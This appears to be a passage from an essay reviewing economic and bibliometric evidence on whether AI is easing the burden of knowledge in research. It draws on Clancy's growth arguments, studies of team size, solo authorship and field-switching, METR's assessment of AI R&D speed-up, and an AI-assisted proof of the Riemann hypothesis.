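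He sees three routes from there to growth ten times as fast:

- People could assign huge numbers of AIs to the tasks AI can already do, and do them so well that the other tasks need only a tenth as much work.
- AI could suddenly take over 90% of the tasks, which would free everyone to work on the remaining 10%.
- AI could take over everything, including the production of more AI researchers, so that growth feeds on itself.

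Clancy doubts the first route because computing power has already grown enormously without a noticeable jump in economic growth. The second takes time because people must move into very different work, such as from doing science to running a company. He also expects many smaller obstacles. New drugs take a long time to show their effects, workers may refuse to share data that would help replace them, and both sides in a patent dispute can use AI to prolong it.

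Clancy's best evidence comes from the many countries that are about 50 years behind the United States in the technology they use. They can catch up without inventing anything, and they can borrow the money to invest. Even so, the most successful of them have grown by about 10% a year, with perhaps 15% in an exceptional year. Growth of 20% has almost always come from small countries discovering natural resources. He therefore put the chance of explosive growth, meaning around 20% a year, at only 10–20%.

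Countries that were catching up had access to better technology, but their workforces could not multiply in a few years, as a workforce of AIs might. Their experience is therefore probably a better guide to how quickly people adopt inventions than to how fast a largely automated economy could grow.

Tom Davidson, a former colleague of Clancy's, had argued on the same podcast that explosive growth was likely. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested he would reply that people would direct AI at the frictions themselves, for instance by running many experiments on humans in parallel. Clancy answered that strong incentives often fail to solve hard problems quickly. Parallel trials would help researchers test more drugs, but they would not shorten the wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear. Davidson's argument is stronger for frictions that come from poor planning or a shortage of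 skilled people. Clancy has also debated the question with Tamay Besiroglu in the magazine Asterisk.

On the third route, Clancy thinks machines may well be able to do nearly everything eventually. But if that takes a long time, people will already be rich and may want things that machines cannot provide. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, can stream her music but still pay a lot to see her in person.

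Lifting the burden could also make advanced biology easier to misuse. Clancy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that misuse has been hard partly because the work takes long training, collaboration and skills that are difficult to learn from a text. An AI that lets honest researchers do without these could do the same for malicious ones. Clancy still favours faster science, combined with separate work to reduce the risks.

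### Could AI make research harder?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a less obvious way AI could slow research. In the model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and people use the condensed version to come up with new ideas. People with too little condensed knowledge have nothing to build on, and those with too much become overloaded, so each researcher is most productive at some level in between.

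Faster AI progress makes researchers more productive when they have very little condensed knowledge, because it lets them take in more. It also helps when they have too much, because it relieves the overload. But when they have slightly less than the best amount, AI filters out material they could still have used, and their productivity falls. Mi and colleagues' example of what a filter might discard is the grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which later made highways safer.

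Economic growth still rises in this "AI trap", because a larger share of the workforce moves into research and makes up for each person's lower productivity. Mi and colleagues do not test the model against data, and its result depends on the assumption that AI discards useful material. Jones instead expects AI to bring people ideas from distant fields. Both could be right about different tools, since a company's specialized system may well leave out knowledge from other industries, while a general language model was at least trained on text about them.

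In the model, new ideas also come only from humans, which matters for whether AI could bring about the simplifying revolution that Jones hoped for. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl see AI mainly as a tool for searching enormous numbers of possible combinations. They assume that human judgment will remain essential for at least some tasks for the next decade or so, especially where data are scarce. One such task is abductive inference, the step from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. New theories in physics often begin this way, and physics offers few such puzzles for AI to learn from. Mi and colleagues cite Felin and Holweg, who go further, arguing that AI can do no more than imitate, because it learns from past data.

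That last argument would also rule out Copernicus's advance, since he relied largely on old observations and arranged them differently. Jones suggests that creativity may consist of search and combination, in which case it need not be uniquely human. But his main examples, GNoME and the protein-folding system AlphaFold, don't settle the matter, because they produced materials and protein structures, not a theory that lets the next generation skip what the last one had to learn.

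AI may also need simple theories less than people do. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions without a simple theory of how proteins fold, which spares them some learning. But if AI increasingly makes discoveries in a form that only AI can follow, people who want to understand or check them will have more to learn than before.

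## Has AI begun to lift it?

In 2024 Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he would see shrinking scientific teams as one early sign that explosive growth was more likely, because researchers would be handing their co-authors' work to AI. By late 2026, average team size had not clearly begun to fall. The share of papers with a single author has stopped falling in many fields, and more scientists publish outside their own field, but nobody has shown that AI caused either change. The strongest evidence that AI has begun to lift the burden comes from mathematics and AI research, where AI now does some of the research.

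Clancy thought rapid adoption across many sectors might be a better sign, because his doubts about explosive growth rest on the frictions that slow adoption. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, note that large language models have spread through nearly every domain, at a pace rarely seen with earlier general-purpose technologies. This is only weak evidence for explosive growth, because anyone can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and most of Clancy's frictions come later, when people have to retrain, run trials or reorganize their work.

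Jones's theory also suggests that if the burden were lifting, people would need less training, move between fields more easily and achieve more individually.

### Are teams shrinking?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. The average number of authors per paper kept rising after 2022 much as it had before. The one notable exception was that computer science teams in Asia began to grow faster, which is the opposite of Clancy's sign.

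Average team size can rise even while more people work alone, so Matsui's *Return of the solo author* (2026) measures the share of single-author papers in a database of over 300 million works. That share had been falling for decades. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the decline slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The share began to rise in 11 of them, though solo papers are still a small minority.

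Fields differ roughly as one would expect if AI were replacing co-authors. In mathematics, psychology and computer science, the annual change in the solo share was about 1.7 percentage points higher after 2022 than before. In chemistry and physics, where co-authors often run experiments or instruments, it hardly moved. The pattern also holds among researchers who had never published alone, so an influx of new people does not explain it.

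The timing fits less well. Many of the papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed, and the large collaborations of the pandemic were ending at about the same time. In the journals that the database covered throughout, the decline slowed sharply but did not reverse. Matsui accepts that the evidence is correlational and cannot rule out that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce low-quality articles, wrote some of the new solo papers.

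Matsui also found that average team size levelled off or fell in most fields, which seems to contradict Bekkerman and colleagues. The choice of papers may explain part of the difference. Bekkerman and colleagues took their computer science, mathematics and physics papers from a preprint server, and among preprints Matsui too found that team size in several fields continued its earlier trend.

Authors in the journal PLOS ONE state who did what, so Bianchini and Coroama used 117,211 of its papers from 2018 to 2025 to study how teams divide their work. After 2022, fewer people shared each task, such as developing the idea or writing the paper, and each person took on a narrower range of tasks. These changes were strongest in teams whose members had never worked together, perhaps because established teams are slow to change their habits. Teams also became slightly smaller.

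This fits the idea that AI now provides some of the help co-authors used to give, although the study did not observe who used AI. The evidence is also about the tasks researchers do, not what they know, so it would not show that a statistician had used AI to learn some biology if they still did only the statistics.

*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) studied the same journal and found that teams shrank mainly where the first author was not a native English speaker. Some of these authors may have needed a colleague to help with their English, and a chatbot can give that help without doing much to reduce the burden of knowledge.

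### Are researchers moving between fields?

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 share would have been about 29%.

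Zheng and colleagues also measured how much each paper's references differed from those its author had recently used. The difference shrank slightly between 2011 and 2022, as we would expect if expertise was narrowing, but by 2025 it had risen above its 2011 level. Of the recent findings, this looks most like a reversal of the trend Jones described.

Established scientists changed direction more than before, while junior scientists hardly did. If AI were making broad training easier, junior scientists should have gained the most, so scientists are probably using AI more as a collaborator than as a tutor.

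It is also unclear how much of the change AI caused. Zheng and colleagues estimated from the wording of papers how much each author used AI to write. Heavy users explored more fields than light users, but they did so even before ChatGPT. The gap widened afterwards. AI may have led people who were already curious to explore more widely, or they may have done so anyway.

People who publish across many fields usually have co-authors from many fields. This link was weaker among heavy AI users, and it weakened further after 2022. That is harder to explain by curiosity alone, but it is what we would expect if AI were supplying some of the expertise that used to come from collaborators.

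The results for Matsui's solo authors are less encouraging. Their papers after 2022 covered a 23% narrower range of topics than those of people publishing with co-authors, and had moved no further from their earlier work. AI seems to help them finish alone some of the work they used to do with others, without giving them the breadth of a team.

Individual scientists could also become broader while science as a whole becomes narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million natural science papers spanning several generations of AI and found that research using AI concentrates in the areas with the most data. In Jones's model, this would increase crowding, since more people would duplicate one another's work. However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using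 AI tends to be more novel and to attract more citations.

The range of topics studied does not yet show a new narrowing across whole fields. Bekkerman and colleagues found that topic diversity stayed flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it had been falling since well before 2022, and the fall has slowed a little. The health and life sciences seemed to narrow abruptly after 2022, but most of that narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licensing statements.

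### Is training getting shorter?

No study shows that researchers now finish their training sooner because of AI. It is too early to expect one, since a student who started a doctorate when ChatGPT came out would only be finishing about now. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI become project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who do not, but this may be because ambitious or well-funded people are quicker to adopt AI.

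Researchers use AI to learn. Bianchini and Coroama cite OpenAI figures for June and July 2026 in which reading and acquiring knowledge made up more than 35% of scientific research requests to ChatGPT, compared with about 7% for generating ideas and hypotheses.

It is doubtful that they learn faster this way. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal and Blodgett (2026) ran an eight-day experiment in which people taught themselves about a subject using either ChatGPT or Google Search. The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially in critical thinking about the subject. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online learning platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

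AI's effect on learning seems to depend on how people use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. The model made no difference on average. People who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

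These experiments do not test doctoral training, and a system designed for teaching might do better than a general chatbot. But they give no reason to think that AI has already made learning much easier, as the tutor in the extended model would have to. Matsui adds that junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing senior researchers' analysis and writing. If senior researchers hand this work to AI, their students may lose some of that training.

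### Is each researcher achieving more?

In Hao and colleagues' data, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. But paper counts are a poor measure of progress, particularly when AI makes papers easier to write. No study has yet shown a recovery in research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measured it.

The best evidence that AI speeds up research comes from the companies that make it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for 11 weeks (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

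The figure is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. And the estimate describes the pace of a whole company rather than progress per researcher.

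METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against Jones's view that bottlenecks are strong. The doubling is not evidence against his view, because in his main example research could go up to 2.25 times as fast even if AI took over none of the tasks that people still do. A speed-up well beyond that would be a better test.

Progress in AI research may not carry over to laboratory sciences. AI researchers run their experiments on computers and can often score the results automatically, so they avoid the long waits of drug development. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's staff build the tool they use, so they face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

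### When AI does the research itself

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. They proved a more general statement that implies the original conjecture. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together in about 2050.

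The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Members of the Lean community compiled the code independently and confirmed that it passes. People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the Riemann hypothesis, but this takes much less expertise than following the argument. When DeepTech published its report, mathematicians had not yet worked out how the proof works.

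AI can ease the burden of knowledge by reducing how much a person must learn to reach the frontier, as when a biologist relies on AI for the statistics. It can also bypass the burden by making the discovery itself, so that no person has to reach the frontier. The Riemann proof is closer to a bypass, although a trained number theorist took part.

Clancy's sign and the other markers all describe human researchers, so they should change if AI eases the burden. But if AI bypasses it, progress could speed up a lot while human teams stay the same size and students train for just as long.

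### Does the burden move to checking and understanding?

If AI produces more results, people may spend more of their time checking them, choosing among them and making sense of them. The proof assistant Lean does most of the checking for formal proofs, but there is no comparable tool for most scientific papers.

The preprint server arXiv has already run into this problem. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit. Each person may submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026).

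Avasthi objects that human moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. This is a fair objection, but the bottleneck is narrow. Moderators screen papers but do not referee them, and many of the extra papers may contain little that anyone needs to know. The limit shows that AI can produce papers faster than volunteers can process them, but not that useful knowledge is going unread.

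Mathematicians' main work may become choosing questions and understanding the answers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that society will still need mathematicians to decide which questions matter and to interpret the answers. They accept that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too, but they hold that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding, which more theorems alone do not achieve.

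Human understanding of a discovery matters for economic growth if the next discovery depends on it. An engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof. If AI also does the follow-up research, human understanding may be valuable for its own sake without limiting the pace of discovery. But where people still choose the direction of research or have to notice mistakes, some people have to keep learning what AI has found.

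AI may be making early-career mathematicians less willing to stay in the field. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and that more than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation. They answered before the Riemann proof. The survey began at MIT and spread informally, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, and those who said they were less inclined to stay may not actually leave.

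The survey makes one marker of the burden of knowledge, the length of training, harder to interpret, though it does not measure the burden itself. In Jones's model, people invest less in learning when a research career pays less. If AI makes that career less rewarding, training could become shorter even if researchers still need to learn just as much to reach the frontier.
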